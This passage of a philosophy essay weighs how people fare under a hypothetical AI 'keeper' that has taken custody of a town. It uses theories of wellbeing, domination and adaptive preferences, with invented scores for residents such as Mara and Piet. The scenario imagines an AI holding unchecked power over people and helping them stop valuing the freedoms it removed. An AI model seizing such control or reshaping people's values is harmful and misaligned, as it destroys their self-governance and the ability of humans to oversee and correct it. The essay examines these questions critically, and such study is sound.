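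Milder cases cause a different problem. *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* points out that depressed people who want almost nothing get nearly all of it, so a desire theory seems to rate them as fairly well off. The problem is worst if we score people by the share of their desires they fulfil. A man who wants only quiet and a dark room, and has both, would score 100 percent, well ahead of Mara in her free town. His total would be tiny, which is a good reason to prefer totals, but even a tiny positive total seems too high for someone in his condition.

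Tiberius faces much the same difficulty. She and DeYoung explain the badness of pain and nausea by people's aversions to them. They accept that a person too depressed to have any goals presents a separate problem, which they hope psychology can solve. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why this is a problem for Tiberius, who wants to judge a life from the person's own evaluative point of view. If the depressed person truly cares about nothing, she doesn't care about her own condition either, so calling her life bad appeals to facts outside that point of view.

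The case is easier for agency theories. Raibley holds that a person fares badly by departing from the model of robust agency, and someone who values nothing, enjoys nothing and can't start anything departs from it about as far as a conscious person can. *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance* (Gorman 2020) describes one way this happens. In melancholic depression, a person may know what she would like to be moved by but fail to form the desire, so she fails to govern herself even though nobody else is stopping her. This differs from the usual philosophical view that people lose control of themselves when stray urges overpower them or when they can't reflect on what they want.

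A drawback of this answer is that the model gives no obvious zero point for wellbeing. Mathison rejects pure perfectionism, the view that wellbeing is the development of one's nature, because nobody can develop their nature by a negative amount. Resemblance to a model can't be negative either. It can decrease until none is left, but that alone doesn't tell us when doing less well becomes doing badly. Everyone departs from the model a little. Raibley would need to add a threshold to his theory before we could use it to judge whether Mara's life was worth living.

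The joint theory that he and Tiberius now defend makes it easier to rank Mara above the person who values nothing. If valuing things wholeheartedly is good in itself, then her love of nursing and her commitment to the town add something to her life even while the keeper frustrates them. Frankl's prisoners no longer valued anything in this way. So a keeper whose residents slowly lost interest in everything would serve them worse than one whose residents were still angry about the bus routes, although the simple sum could give the angry residents a lower score.

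### Comparing custody with extinction

Suppose we were certain that Mara's life in custody was worth living. In her case, the comparison with extinction would be fairly simple, since she is already alive and would lose the rest of her life. But extinction would also prevent later generations from being born, and that doesn't deprive anyone of anything in the same way. Even if their lives would go well, it is a separate question whether that makes it good to create them.

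In a 1980 letter that Mathison quotes, Peter Singer compared creating a desire to entering a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the desire merely cancels. If we treat Mara's values this way, each starts as a debit equal to its weight, for a total of −100. The free town cancels 66 points and leaves her at −34, while open custody cancels at most 46 and leaves her at −54 at best. Extinction would then be better than custody, but only because it would be better than any life with an unmet desire, including life in the free town. Singer later gave up this view because it implied that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

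Related views still have defenders. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) examines theories that reject intrinsic positive value and hold that less of some bad thing is always better. The book argues that such theories can still make sense of wellbeing and of lives worth living, by treating things as good because of how they relate to other things. Someone who accepted such a theory would judge custody both by the harms it prevented, such as illness, violence and grief, and by what it frustrated.

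Anyone who thinks that good lives add value to the world still has to add up different people's lives. The total depends on how many people the keeper supports, for how long, and what they care about. It also depends on whether a bad life should count for more, morally, than a life that is good to the same degree. Woodard treats this as a separate question from how much bad things weigh within a single life. With equal weights and the agency condition, a town with nine people like Mara for every one like Piet has a total value of zero.

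## Does dependence on the keeper's goodwill lower wellbeing?

The scores so far count only what happens to people. Piet, the bass player, does at least as well in open custody as he did in the free town. But he has his family, his music and his comfort only as long as the keeper allows them. The keeper could break up the band tomorrow, or move his children to the far end of its territory, and he could neither appeal nor leave. Suppose it never does either, and Piet plays every Friday for forty years and dies content. Did his dependence on the keeper make his life worse?

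### Success that could easily have failed

Raibley's theory gives a reason to answer yes. He notes that most theories of wellbeing consider only what actually happens, but his model of a flourishing agent also includes being stably disposed to realise one's values. A disposition depends partly on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. A glass on a shelf, for example, is fragile because it would break if it fell. On his theory, how well people are doing therefore depends partly on "nearby" possibilities, which are situations that differ only a little from the actual one.

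One of Raibley's examples is a woman with anorexia who, by luck, avoids many of the pains that usually come with it. She may keep her job and her friends. Raibley still denies that her life could be going exceptionally well, because her poor health makes her success at everything else precarious.

Applied to Piet, the argument looks like this:

1. Other things being equal, people fare better if they are stably disposed to realise their values.
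2. The disposition is stable only if they would still succeed in most nearby situations.
3. In many nearby situations, the keeper withdraws its permission and Piet fails.
4. Therefore, Piet fares less well than someone who has the same successes without depending on a keeper.

Many philosophers would reject the first premise. The second is unclear about whether changes outside Piet count, and the third is true of only some keepers.

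### Harms that never happen

They would object that a harm has to happen to somebody, and if the band never closed, its possible closure took nothing from Piet. Raibley replies that people rarely know which situation will come about, and suggests that our concept of wellbeing may have developed to suit this ignorance. He compares wellbeing with moral rightness, which some philosophers define by the results an act could reasonably be expected to have, rather than its actual results.

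The comparison doesn't help him much. A doctor who prescribes the best available drug acts rightly even if the patient has a rare reaction and dies. We judge the doctor by what she could have expected, but we need another concept for what happened to the patient, and that concept seems to be wellbeing. By the time of Piet's funeral, nobody has to guess what the keeper will do.

Ben Bradley, a hedonist, has an argument that would exclude dispositions. As Raibley explains it, Bradley holds that the basic goods in a life must owe their value entirely to their own internal features. If pleasure were good only when it was secure, pleasure alone wouldn't be the basic good. Dale Dorsey and Jens Johansson point out that a basic good could be complex. Raibley could then say that what benefits Piet is playing music securely, and Bradley's argument would not count against this claim.

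Raibley's view is more convincing about how someone is doing at a particular time than about how their life went. A man with an undetected aneurysm isn't doing well this morning, even if he feels fine. But if it never bursts and he dies of something else at ninety, it would be strange to rate his whole life lower because of it. Similarly, Piet may be in a worse position on any given Friday than a bass player who needs nobody's permission, but this matters little when judging his forty years as a whole.

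Dependence can also cause actual harm. Piet might keep quiet about a cruel rule because he fears for the band, flatter the keeper, or never start a long project because he doubts he could finish it. Even someone who thinks only actual events matter would count these harms against custody. How common they are would depend on the keeper.

### A capricious keeper, a reliable one and a fixed one

Three hypothetical keepers treat Piet equally well. The capricious keeper changes its policies on a whim, though by luck none of its whims has affected him yet. The reliable keeper could close the band at any time but almost certainly won't. The fixed keeper can't change its policy, perhaps because its makers built it that way and nobody can now alter it. In the free town, a rent rise or a change of shifts at the warehouse could end Piet's playing, and all three keepers remove those dangers. The figures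 below are invented.

| | Chance each year that Piet loses the band | Chance that he keeps it for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious keeper | 20% | 1% |
| Free town | 2% | 67% |
| Reliable keeper | 0.1% | 98% |
| Fixed keeper | 0% | 100% |

Raibley's argument counts heavily against the capricious keeper. But it seems to favour the reliable keeper over the free town, since Piet's success would survive more possible setbacks under that keeper. The argument is an objection to insecurity, and being subject to a dependable keeper can make people more secure than being free. This makes it awkward to use against custody in general.

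The result depends partly on what "nearby" means. The reliable keeper is very unlikely to close the band, but a single decision would be enough. If nearby situations are those that need only a small change, Piet's success is fragile even under this keeper, but it is robust if they are those that might well come about. Raibley cares about nearby situations because we don't know which will be actual, and this reason fits the second reading better.

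A stronger reason to worry about the reliable keeper is that everything Piet cares about depends on the keeper at once. Suppose that in the free town his family life, his music and his comfort each have a 2 percent chance of collapsing in any year, independently of one another. The chance that all three collapse in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. If the reliable keeper has a 0.1 percent chance each year of turning against him and taking everything away, the chance of losing all three is 1,000 in a million, 125 times as high. The real gap would be smaller, because troubles in a free town also come together, as when someone loses a job and then a home. But the backup strategies that help Raibley's model agent succeed are hard to find in custody, where every alternative needs the keeper's permission.

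The fixed keeper has a different drawback. If Piet wants to take up sailing at fifty and the keeper's rules forbid boats, neither good behaviour nor good argument will get him one. The reliable keeper might make an exception. A fixed policy protects the values it happens to permit, so it is better suited to a man with settled values than to a twelve-year-old girl who doesn't yet know what she cares about.

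### A captive who keeps every ability

All of this assumes that the keeper's behaviour can affect the stability of Piet's disposition. But the states that Raibley lists as the disposition's basis, such as good health and good judgement, all belong to the person. A pianist locked in a cell without a piano could have them all, at least at first, and lack only the opportunity to play.

Dispositions ordinarily survive a lack of opportunity. In *Restating the claims*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2018) gives the example of a gold-digger, who is still disposed to sponge on a man after the man has lost his money. By the same reasoning, the pianist is still disposed to play. If this is the kind of disposition that matters, even the capricious keeper does not affect Piet's wellbeing until it acts or frightens him. The argument from dispositions would then give a reason to think that illness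 and poor judgement lower wellbeing, but no reason to think that dependence itself does.

Raibley's reply about ignorance supports the opposite conclusion, because people are just as ignorant of their surroundings as of their bodies. If not knowing whether he will fall ill makes Piet's resistance to illness part of his wellbeing, not knowing whether the keeper will turn on him should make his protection from the keeper part of it too. Raibley has also included resources among the things a robust agent needs, and money in the bank isn't a character trait. We also can't always separate what a person can do from what their surroundings allow. For example, whether a woman in a wheelchair can visit her sister depends on both the strength of her arms and whether there is a working lift.

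But counting every outside danger would go too far. If an asteroid narrowly missed the earth in 1950 and nobody noticed, it is hard to believe that everyone alive was doing badly that week. A reasonable compromise is to count only the lasting conditions that people rely on when they pursue what they value, which would include the lift and the keeper's policy but not the asteroid. This keeps the argument relevant to custody, but it goes beyond Raibley's account of the disposition.

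The distinction between ability and opportunity also becomes less important with time. On the day custody begins, Mara can nurse as well as ever but has no patients. After fifteen years without any, she would probably be a poor nurse, so she would have lost something whichever of the two matters.

### The slave with a kindly master

Republican political philosophers, whose name comes from ancient Rome rather than the American party, think that even a perfectly dependable master makes people unfree. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to a Roman image of a slave who may do much as he likes, but only because his kind master lets him.

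In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere more or less at will in the other's choices. Interfering means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty. He makes the same point with Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Pettit imagines that her husband, Torvald, has no wish to dominate her but does so anyway because the law gives him so much power.

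On this definition, both the capricious keeper and the reliable keeper dominate Piet. Pettit recognises the risk that someone will use such a power as one reason for concern, and the fact that they have it as another. The reliable keeper is very unlikely to use the power, which almost removes the first concern but leaves the second unchanged.

The fixed keeper is harder to classify. If its rules guarantee every band a rehearsal room and it can't break them, it has no power to take Piet's room away. But Pettit allows that a group following ready-made plans can dominate people. His example is a team of lifesavers with a plan for each kind of emergency, who would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A keeper whose fixed rules let it decide which bands deserved a room would be in a similar position. And whatever its rules say about music, the fixed keeper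 interferes with Mara every day, because it has removed her option of governing her town.

Niko Kolodny argues that republicans worry too much about what happens in imaginary worlds. Any group of people could in principle unite against somebody, so on the republican view everybody seems to be dominated all the time. Then Mara would be dominated in the free town too, and we couldn't use the definition to distinguish the town from custody. Pettit replies that a group that might one day form and gain power over you is different from an agent that has such power now. Mara's neighbours could conspire against her, but until they do, no one in the town has the kind of power over her that the keeper has.

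Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint in cases like slavery is about ranking below another person. He adds that only natural persons can rank above one another in this way, so an AI keeper could not make Piet its inferior, however powerful it was. But he accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable for other reasons.

### Measuring freedom by probable interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer believe they can explain what is wrong with the kindly master without mentioning domination. They measure freedom by the absence of interference, but they count probable as well as actual interference. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* sets out their argument that how free people are at a given time depends partly on how likely it is, at that time, that others will interfere with them later. If the interference never comes, that doesn't change how free they were. People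 exposed to unchecked power are in fact more likely to suffer interference, so the slave is less free than he seems.

Their account fits the capricious keeper well. It implies that Piet was not very free in his first year under that keeper, even though by luck he kept the band for decades. It differs greatly from Pettit's account on the reliable keeper. If the chance of interference is only 0.1 percent a year, Piet is almost completely free to play in his band. He is arguably freer than he was when a rent rise could have stopped the band from playing, depending on whether a rent rise counts as interference.

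Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks why the two definitions should lead to the same judgements about who is free. Domination may be a kind of probable interference, or the two may be distinct but usually occur together. The case of the reliable keeper suggests that they are distinct, because the keeper has complete power and hardly ever uses it against anything Piet wants to do. Human masters are seldom so dependable, which may be why it is hard to imagine a kindly master without suspecting that his kindness won't last.

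People who trust their keeper raise a further problem for Pettit. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that his answer to Kramer and Carter leads to a dilemma. One way out is to concede that domination doesn't limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. Piet might well see his custody that way, and the republican complaint would then no longer apply to him. But Pettit could hardly avoid conceding the same about a contented slave who was sure that his master knew best.

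### Unfree, but worse off?

Even if Pettit is right about freedom, it doesn't follow that Piet's life goes worse for him. People can lose freedom without losing wellbeing, as might happen when a law removes an option they would never have wanted. So an opponent of custody also has to show that being under the keeper's power is bad for Piet himself.

Pettit's work on love, honesty and respect suggests one way to do this. According to *Restating the claims*, people give us these goods only if they would treat us well across a wide range of circumstances, including very unlikely ones. A man who looks after his wife, but would stop if she changed jobs or put on weight, gives her care but not love. Pettit explains that it isn't enough for others to be likely to treat us well. With natural dangers such as a virus, we want only to make harm less probable, so we get vaccinated. When the danger comes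 from another person's will, we also want security, which is why people want the protection of the law even among friendly neighbours.

On this account, the fixed keeper is more like the weather, and Piet can reasonably be satisfied with good odds. The reliable keeper has a will, so he needs more than good odds from it. It might provide some of this by caring about him in a way that made it unthinkable to close the band for its own convenience. But Pettit holds that respect, unlike love, also requires the law to constrain the more powerful party. Piet could have the keeper's love, if an AI can love, and still lack its respect, because no law constrains a keeper.

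Pettit doesn't try to settle whether lacking respect in this sense lowers Piet's wellbeing. He assumes that a life truly worth living needs attachment, virtue and respect, and he explains how they are structured without trying to prove that they are valuable. A reader who thinks Piet is missing nothing could accept the whole account and add that a contented man may do without his keeper's respect as long as his family and the band respect him.

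Theories based on what people value can explain more directly why dependence lowers wellbeing for someone who cares about being nobody's subject. She fails at this every day, even under the most reliable keeper, because the keeper's power over her is a fact about her actual life. The explanation therefore doesn't need to count harms that never happen. Piet has no such value, so it doesn't apply to him. On these theories, dependence could make him worse off only by making his success less secure, and under a sufficiently dependable keeper the effect may be a very small harm or even a benefit.

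The same approach helps with power that nobody knows about. Pettit says that people who later learn that someone had power over their basic liberties will recognise that they were badly placed at the time. Suppose Mara discovered that a keeper had secretly held power over the free town for years and had let every vote stand. She still helped to win the bus stop, so if she valued making a difference to how the town was run, she succeeded. But if she wanted the townspeople to have the final say, she had been failing all along, and those years went less well for her than she thought.

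## Does giving up a value count as a loss?

Piet escapes most of the harm of custody because he never cared about the things it takes away. Mara did care about them, but people can stop caring, and sometimes they should. Tiberius gives the example of Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels but has no talent for it. If she carries on, writing will bring her only frustration. Tiberius suggests looking for another way to realise the same values, such as an art she is better at, or the creative side of something she already does well. Suppose she takes up garden design and is good at it. Few people would think that giving up her dream of publishing a novel had left her worse off.

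On Tiberius's theory, what is good for people now is whatever brings them closer to a life of high fulfilment over time, and some of their present values may stand in the way. But Jane has to be capable of giving up her dream of being a writer. If she never will, years of trying to talk her out of it may do her no good.

Jane can't change course too often, because fulfilling her values requires some stability. If she dropped gardens for pottery as soon as they became difficult, and then dropped pottery too, she would never get far with anything. Raibley's values-based approach similarly counts goals and relationships with which people "strongly (and stably)" identify. But too much stability would keep Jane at her desk for life. Tiberius treats the right amount as a difficult practical question and gives no formula for it.

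Jane keeps her core values and changes only how she lives by them. Mara may have to go further. Suppose that after five years of open custody she no longer cares about nursing or about having a say in the town. This is more than resignation, because she wouldn't stand for the council even if it reopened tomorrow. How she came to change may also matter, so suppose for now that nobody tricked or pressured her. She does as well as before with her family, her music and her comfort. Is she now better off?

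### Which values to judge by

The answer depends on which of her values we use, and on what happens to the weights.

| Values used to score Mara's life | Free town | Open custody | Open custody, with agency condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, as she held them in the free town | 66 | 6 | −4 |
| The three she still holds, with their old weights | 36 | 46 | 36 |
| The three she still holds, scaled up to total 100 | 65 | 84 | 65 |

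By her old values, custody scores the same as before, because her circumstances haven't changed. Her remaining values have a combined weight of 55 and give her 46 points, or 36 with the condition. If we scale their weights up to total 100, she gets 84, or 65 with the condition. She scored 66 in the free town by the values she held there. So her life in custody could be a disaster, a moderate decline or an improvement, depending on how we score it.

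Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, holds that we should judge whether a man led a prudent life by his own concept of the good. But he notes that people's values keep changing, so we still have to decide which ones to use.

Judging Mara by her old values explains why a friend from the wards might grieve for her. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a view with a similar result, on which a person's future good is whatever they would want now if they could foresee and fully imagine the consequences of every option. The day before custody began, a picture of her contented later self would have appalled Mara, so on this view that future would have been bad for her.

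But people often outgrow their old values without seeming to lose anything. Tiberius notes that having children profoundly changes what people value. A woman who once lived for travel may barely leave town for years after her daughter is born. If she no longer wants to go anywhere, it would be odd to count every missed trip as a loss for her.

Perhaps both standpoints are legitimate. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adapted preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. An experience that transforms people can change what is good for them as they now are. This seems plausible for Mara before and after her change, but it doesn't tell someone who must choose today which standpoint to choose from.

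Tiberius's emphasis on total fulfilment over time suggests adding up Mara's years, with each year scored by the values she held in it. Suppose she spends 20 adult years in the free town and 40 in custody. If she never stops caring about the wards and the council, her total is 20 × 66 + 40 × 6 = 1,560. If she stops after five years of custody, it is 20 × 66 + 5 × 6 + 35 × 46 = 2,960. Sixty years in the free town would have given her 3,960. On these figures, letting go nearly doubles her total, but she still has a quarter less fulfilment than she would have had in the free town. Scaling up the weights after her change would raise the total to about 4,300, more than a whole life in the free town.

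On Tiberius's theory, people must go on caring about a value to fulfil it. If Mara had to care about nursing for the rest of her life, her change of heart would cancel the benefit of her twenty years as a nurse. It seems more natural to require only that she cared about nursing while she was doing it well.

### A theory based on the values of the moment

In *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good* (*Philosophical Studies*), Shogenji (2025) holds that someone's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions they are then aware of match the conditions they then value. He calls this theory concurrent dual subjectivism. It is "concurrent" because it counts only the person's awareness and values at that time, and "dual" because it relies on both. He uses "value" more broadly than Tiberius does, for any favourable attitude, including desire, enjoyment and the belief that something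 is good.

People can be aware only of what is true, so on this formulation an election the keeper has faked doesn't benefit Mara. But Shogenji would accept replacing awareness with belief if the theory came with a clear warning against self-deception, because he expects false beliefs to lead people astray sooner or later. With that change, a fake election would do Mara as much good as a real one if the keeper could prevent her false beliefs from leading her astray.

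While Mara still valued nursing, remembering a patient she had helped could also make her life go better at that moment. Now that she doesn't care about nursing, the memory no longer has this effect. Shogenji denies that present values can change how well a person's life went in the past, so Mara's years on the wards keep the value they had for her then.

A theory that takes people's values as given seems to provide no reason for anyone to change them. Shogenji's solution relies on how a way of life can change a person's values. He imagines someone who now places equal value on a career as a modestly successful musician and a life of idle pleasure. If she became a musician, she would probably come to love that life more, because she would be among like-minded people. A life of idle pleasure might bore her, and she might eventually run out of new pleasures she could afford. She should therefore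 choose music, even though an idler might be glad to avoid a musician's hours of practice.

Bykvist (2006) gives a reason to ignore the idler's opinion of the musician's life. *Prudence for Changing Selves* discusses a case in which you are considering marriage and know that you will prefer being single if you marry, and being married if you stay single. Bykvist argues that you should judge each life by how you would feel about it while leading it, and ignore the opinion you would have of it if you never lived it.

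Suppose, for example, that once married you would rate marriage 60 and single life 70. If you stayed single, you would rate single life 40 and marriage 50. Either way, you would prefer the life you didn't choose. But you would rate your own life 60 if married and only 40 if single, so marriage is the better choice.

Shogenji writes W(x | y) for how well life x goes by the values you would have in life y. He recommends comparing lives by W(x | x), so that each life is scored by the values you would have in it. For Mara, we can therefore ignore the 6 points custody gets by her old values and the 36 the free town gets by her new ones. That leaves 66 for the free town and either 46 or 84 for custody, depending on the weights.

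Shogenji might refuse to choose between them. He thinks two lives can be good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal, as may be true of a musician's life and a philosopher's. He says Bykvist overlooks these cases, which are most likely when the two sets of values have little in common. Mara keeps more than half of her old values by weight, so her two lives should be easier to compare than most. But if they aren't comparable, she has no grounds on this theory to regret either.

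His theory implies much clearer advice for her once custody has begun, because the free town is no longer available. She scores 6 if she keeps caring about the wards and the council, or 46 if she stops. Shogenji observes that company and familiarity can change what people value, so she might spend more time with neighbours who have moved on. He also suggests keeping one's values malleable when the future is uncertain, which he connects with the Buddhist idea of non-attachment. As he understands it, non-attachment allows people to try as hard as they can for a goal and drop it once it is clearly out of reach.

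In a footnote, Shogenji imagines a future AI program that asks people about themselves and then advises them on how to live well. A keeper could easily do this job, and on Shogenji's theory it could correctly advise Mara to stop caring about the council it had abolished.

The theory also has trouble with values that come and go. *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires* argues that a simple version of the desire theory that considers only what people want at the time misjudges fleeting and long-standing desires. Suppose the keeper closes the choir every spring and the allotments every autumn, and Mara loses interest in each on the day it closes. On a theory like Shogenji's, the closures never make her life go worse. The paper proposes that the weight of a desire's fulfilment or frustration should depend on the desire's average strength and how long the person holds it. Mara's short-lived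 enthusiasms would then add less to her life than twenty years of nursing did.

Shogenji wouldn't accept the example as evidence, because he gives intuitive judgements about cases no role in deciding between theories. One of his reasons is that ideas of a good life differ so much between cultures. That is a fair warning to philosophers who mostly consult one another. But he also assumes that something can be good for people only if they have a favourable attitude to it, and this is hard to defend without appealing at some point to what seems plausible.

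### Wanting what you already have

If wellbeing is a match between what people want and what they have, they can improve it by changing what they want or what they have. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, argues that the two are equally good. He is replying to the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who denies this in *A Theory of Prudence* (2021).

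Dorsey's example is Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests she needs, or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer being a pilot on Earth. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but he still thinks it would be imprudent to take the pill. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Faith wants to be an astronaut whatever she does today, so this desire gives her a reason to take the tests.
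2. She will want to remain a pilot only if she takes the pill.
3. A fact can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only because the person performs that act.
4. So the prospect of being a contented pilot gives her no reason to take the pill.

The third step prevents people from justifying a choice by changing themselves until they approve of it. But it also requires Dorsey to separate prudence from wellbeing, because in other cases doing what would make a person best off could be a mistake in terms of their own interests.

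Heathwood thinks the example misleads us because people dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and going into space seems a greater achievement than flying a plane. He changes the story so that Faith would come to prefer being a pilot just by thinking about it for longer. Dorsey's argument seems to imply that she would be making a mistake if she went on thinking, which is hard to accept.

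His next case removes all three distractions. Riesen must paint his new house white or grey, and had no view about it before today. He prefers white, but if he thought a little longer he would prefer grey, and he will be happy with whichever he chooses. Dorsey's argument implies that Riesen should pick white immediately, but Heathwood replies that it doesn't matter.

In the last case, Steven is severely depressed and will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life. Either of two drugs would cure him completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other would make him prefer warm weather. He doesn't now care about the weather, or about whether he will later like it. Obviously he should take the drug that will make him enjoy the cold. But he will want cold weather only if he takes that drug, so it isn't clear how Dorsey can agree.

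Steven's case makes it very hard to believe that engineered satisfactions count for nothing. They might still count for less than satisfying desires people already have. Steven had no earlier preference about the weather, and Riesen's preference is a few minutes old, but Faith has wanted to go into space for years. If older and stronger desires count for more, we can agree with Heathwood about Steven and Riesen and still think that Faith would lose something by taking the pill. Heathwood treats the age of her desire as a distraction because Dorsey's argument doesn't depend on it. But age is hard to ignore in Mara's case, since she spent twenty years on the wards and the council.

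Even if Dorsey is right, Mara wouldn't necessarily be imprudent to stop caring about the town. Unlike Faith, who can still become an astronaut, Mara can't get the council back. She also has reasons to change that pass Dorsey's test. For example, she wants to be patient with her children whether or not she still cares about the town, and she would probably be more patient if she stopped brooding over bus routes.

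The keeper's position is much more like Faith's. The keeper could either reopen the wards and the council or help Mara to stop wanting them. Heathwood's view need not imply that these options would be equally good for her, because Faith's pill replaces her old ambition with an equally strong one, whereas Mara has gained nothing in place of what she dropped. If Mara's weights stay as they were, restoring her old life would bring her back to 66, while helping her to stop caring would bring her only to 46.

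### Replacing what people love

The keeper could close that gap by giving Mara something new to love. Suppose she takes up chess and gardening, and they come to matter to her as much as nursing and the council once did. Their combined weight is 45 and her success rate is 0.8, which adds 36 points. She now scores 82, or 72 with the agency condition, both higher than her 66 in the free town. If only the values she holds at the time count, custody has made her better off.

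The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* objects to this kind of reasoning. It adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagined that a pill could replace all his desires. In the adapted version, he loves his spouse Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. After taking the pill he would want only to learn about the world, so he would leave them all and live modestly, reading most of the day. He is already very happy, but he would be happier and satisfy more of his desires, and he would have no false beliefs about his life.

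If only the amount of satisfaction matters, he should take the pill. The same would be true of a pill that made him want to watch paint dry, as long as it raised his satisfaction enough. John Rawls called people who would make such a change "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. One question in the post is whether we can really cherish the people we love if we would leave them for anything that brought us more wellbeing.

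A defender of the pill can say that people often misjudge what is good for them. The post replies that they usually do so by neglecting attitudes they already have or will have later, as when a young man ignores how he will feel at sixty. Arneson isn't making this mistake, because if he refuses the pill, his passion for reading will never exist and so can't be frustrated. The post concludes that newly created attitudes shouldn't outweigh the ones he already has, and that taking the pill would be worse for him if he prefers not to.

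It therefore favours what it calls a preference-affecting view, on which it is good to satisfy people's preferences but neutral to create new preferences and satisfy those. Some philosophers similarly think that it is good to make people happy but neutral to create happy people. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* notes that a desire theorist can say the good thing is either what the person wants or the combination of wanting something and getting it. If the combination is good in itself, the keeper produces a new good whenever it gives Mara both a wish and its fulfilment, but the preference-affecting view denies that this is a reason to do so.

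On that view, chess and gardening can't make up for what Mara lost when custody began. The view also handles Jane's case well, since her gardens fulfil a love of creativity she already had. It is less convincing about parents. Many people count loving their children among the best things in their lives, though that love didn't exist before the children did. If new attachments can never count in favour of a change, a childless couple could gain nothing from having a baby beyond the satisfaction of desires they already had.

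The post considers a compromise in which new satisfactions count, but justify giving up old attachments only if they are large enough to pass some threshold. Its author rejects this because it still imposes too much on people. The compromise seems more plausible than the pure view, because it can allow for parenthood and still protect Sam from being exchanged for a slightly happier life with books. But nobody has said how high the threshold should be, and Mara's gain of 16 points, or 6 with the agency condition, might fall on either side of it.

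Someone could also argue that Arneson's two lives are too different to compare. Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The post points out that we would then have no reason, for the friend's sake, to prevent the accident. By the same reasoning, nobody would have a reason, for Mara's sake, to stop the keeper from replacing everything she loved.

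### Do fewer values leave less to fulfil?

If Mara never takes up chess and just cares about fewer things, her score is 46 if we leave her remaining weights alone and 84 if we scale them up. The case for leaving them alone, much like Mathison's Jell-O objection, is that scaling rewards people for narrowing their lives. With scaling, Mara could have raised her score in the free town from 66 to 70 by ceasing to care about the council, even though it sometimes did what she asked. In custody, she could reach 100 by caring only about comfort. With the old weights, ceasing to care about the council in the free town would lower her score by 10 points, and caring only about comfort in custody would give her a score of just 10.

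Adding up unscaled points has a well-known problem of its own. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* illustrates it with a case from Derek Parfit. Someone could become addicted to a cheap and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes intense pain on withdrawal. As an addict, he would satisfy a strong desire every day, but his life doesn't seem any better for it. If the keeper gave Mara a craving like this with a weight of 20 and always satisfied it, her total would rise from 46 points to 66, the same as in the free town.

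Scaling doesn't solve this problem, because satisfying the craving would also raise her scaled score, from 84 to 88. Tiberius's better answer is that the craving may not be a value at all, since addicts may well not judge their lives by it. So the case gives no reason to prefer scaled weights.

A better argument for scaling is that people may come to care more about what they have left. A widower sometimes becomes more devoted to his grandchildren than he was while his wife was alive. If something like this happens to Mara, her remaining weights actually grow. At her present rate of success, they would have to rise from 55 to about 79 for her to match her 66 points in the free town. Slightly more than half of the care she once gave to nursing and the council would have to shift to her family, her music and her comfort. With the agency condition, she would still fall just short even if all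 of that care shifted.

This depends partly on Mara's psychology. If she now plans her week around rehearsals, and a bad one upsets her more than it used to, music has probably become more important to her. If she treats the band as before and just has more empty afternoons, it probably hasn't. People can stop caring about one thing without caring more about another, just as a mother can have a second child without loving the first one less. Full scaling therefore seems too generous as a general rule. If half the care Mara has withdrawn passes to her three remaining values, in proportion to their weights, she scores 65 in custody, or 51 with the agency condition.

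## Values that people adapt to captivity

Mara's scores after she lets go of nursing and the council don't depend on how she did it. She might have decided one winter that brooding was making her a worse mother, and trained herself to stop caring about the council. Or she might have realised in her sixth year of custody that she hadn't thought about the council for months, and that she now believed it had never achieved much. Most people would find it more troubling if the change had happened without her noticing, even if her life afterwards was the same.

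### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes tells himself that they are sour, and stops wanting them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Jon Elster, a social theorist, used the story in 1983 to describe one kind of adaptation, in which people who can't fulfil a desire come to reject it. On Elster's account, this happens unconsciously, because it relieves the pain of wanting something out of reach.

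Elster contrasted the fox, who adapted without planning to, with people who set out to change their own desires. He called this deliberate change character planning and thought it could be perfectly rational. A Stoic or a Buddhist, for example, may want desires that fit the world and train for years to acquire them.

Elster criticized the utilitarian view that a society should give people what they want. On that view, fencing off the vine doesn't harm the fox, since he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them. And if people's wants adapted to anything, every policy would satisfy them in the end, so the view couldn't help anyone choose between policies. A keeper that promised to satisfy its residents' wants could then set up either open custody or managed custody and keep its promise by waiting twenty years for their wants to adapt.

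It can be hard to tell whether someone has sour grapes, like the fox in the fable, or has deliberately changed what she wants, as a Buddhist might. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggests looking at how far the change extends. The fox still likes sweet grapes and has only turned against this particular bunch, whereas a person who plans her character reconsiders what is worth wanting in general. If Mara dismisses her old council as a talking shop but still admires the people who once fought for the vote, her attitude looks like sour grapes. If she has come to think that it hardly matters who runs the buses so long as they run, her values have changed more broadly. The test isn't perfect, because people can also drift into a general outlook without noticing.

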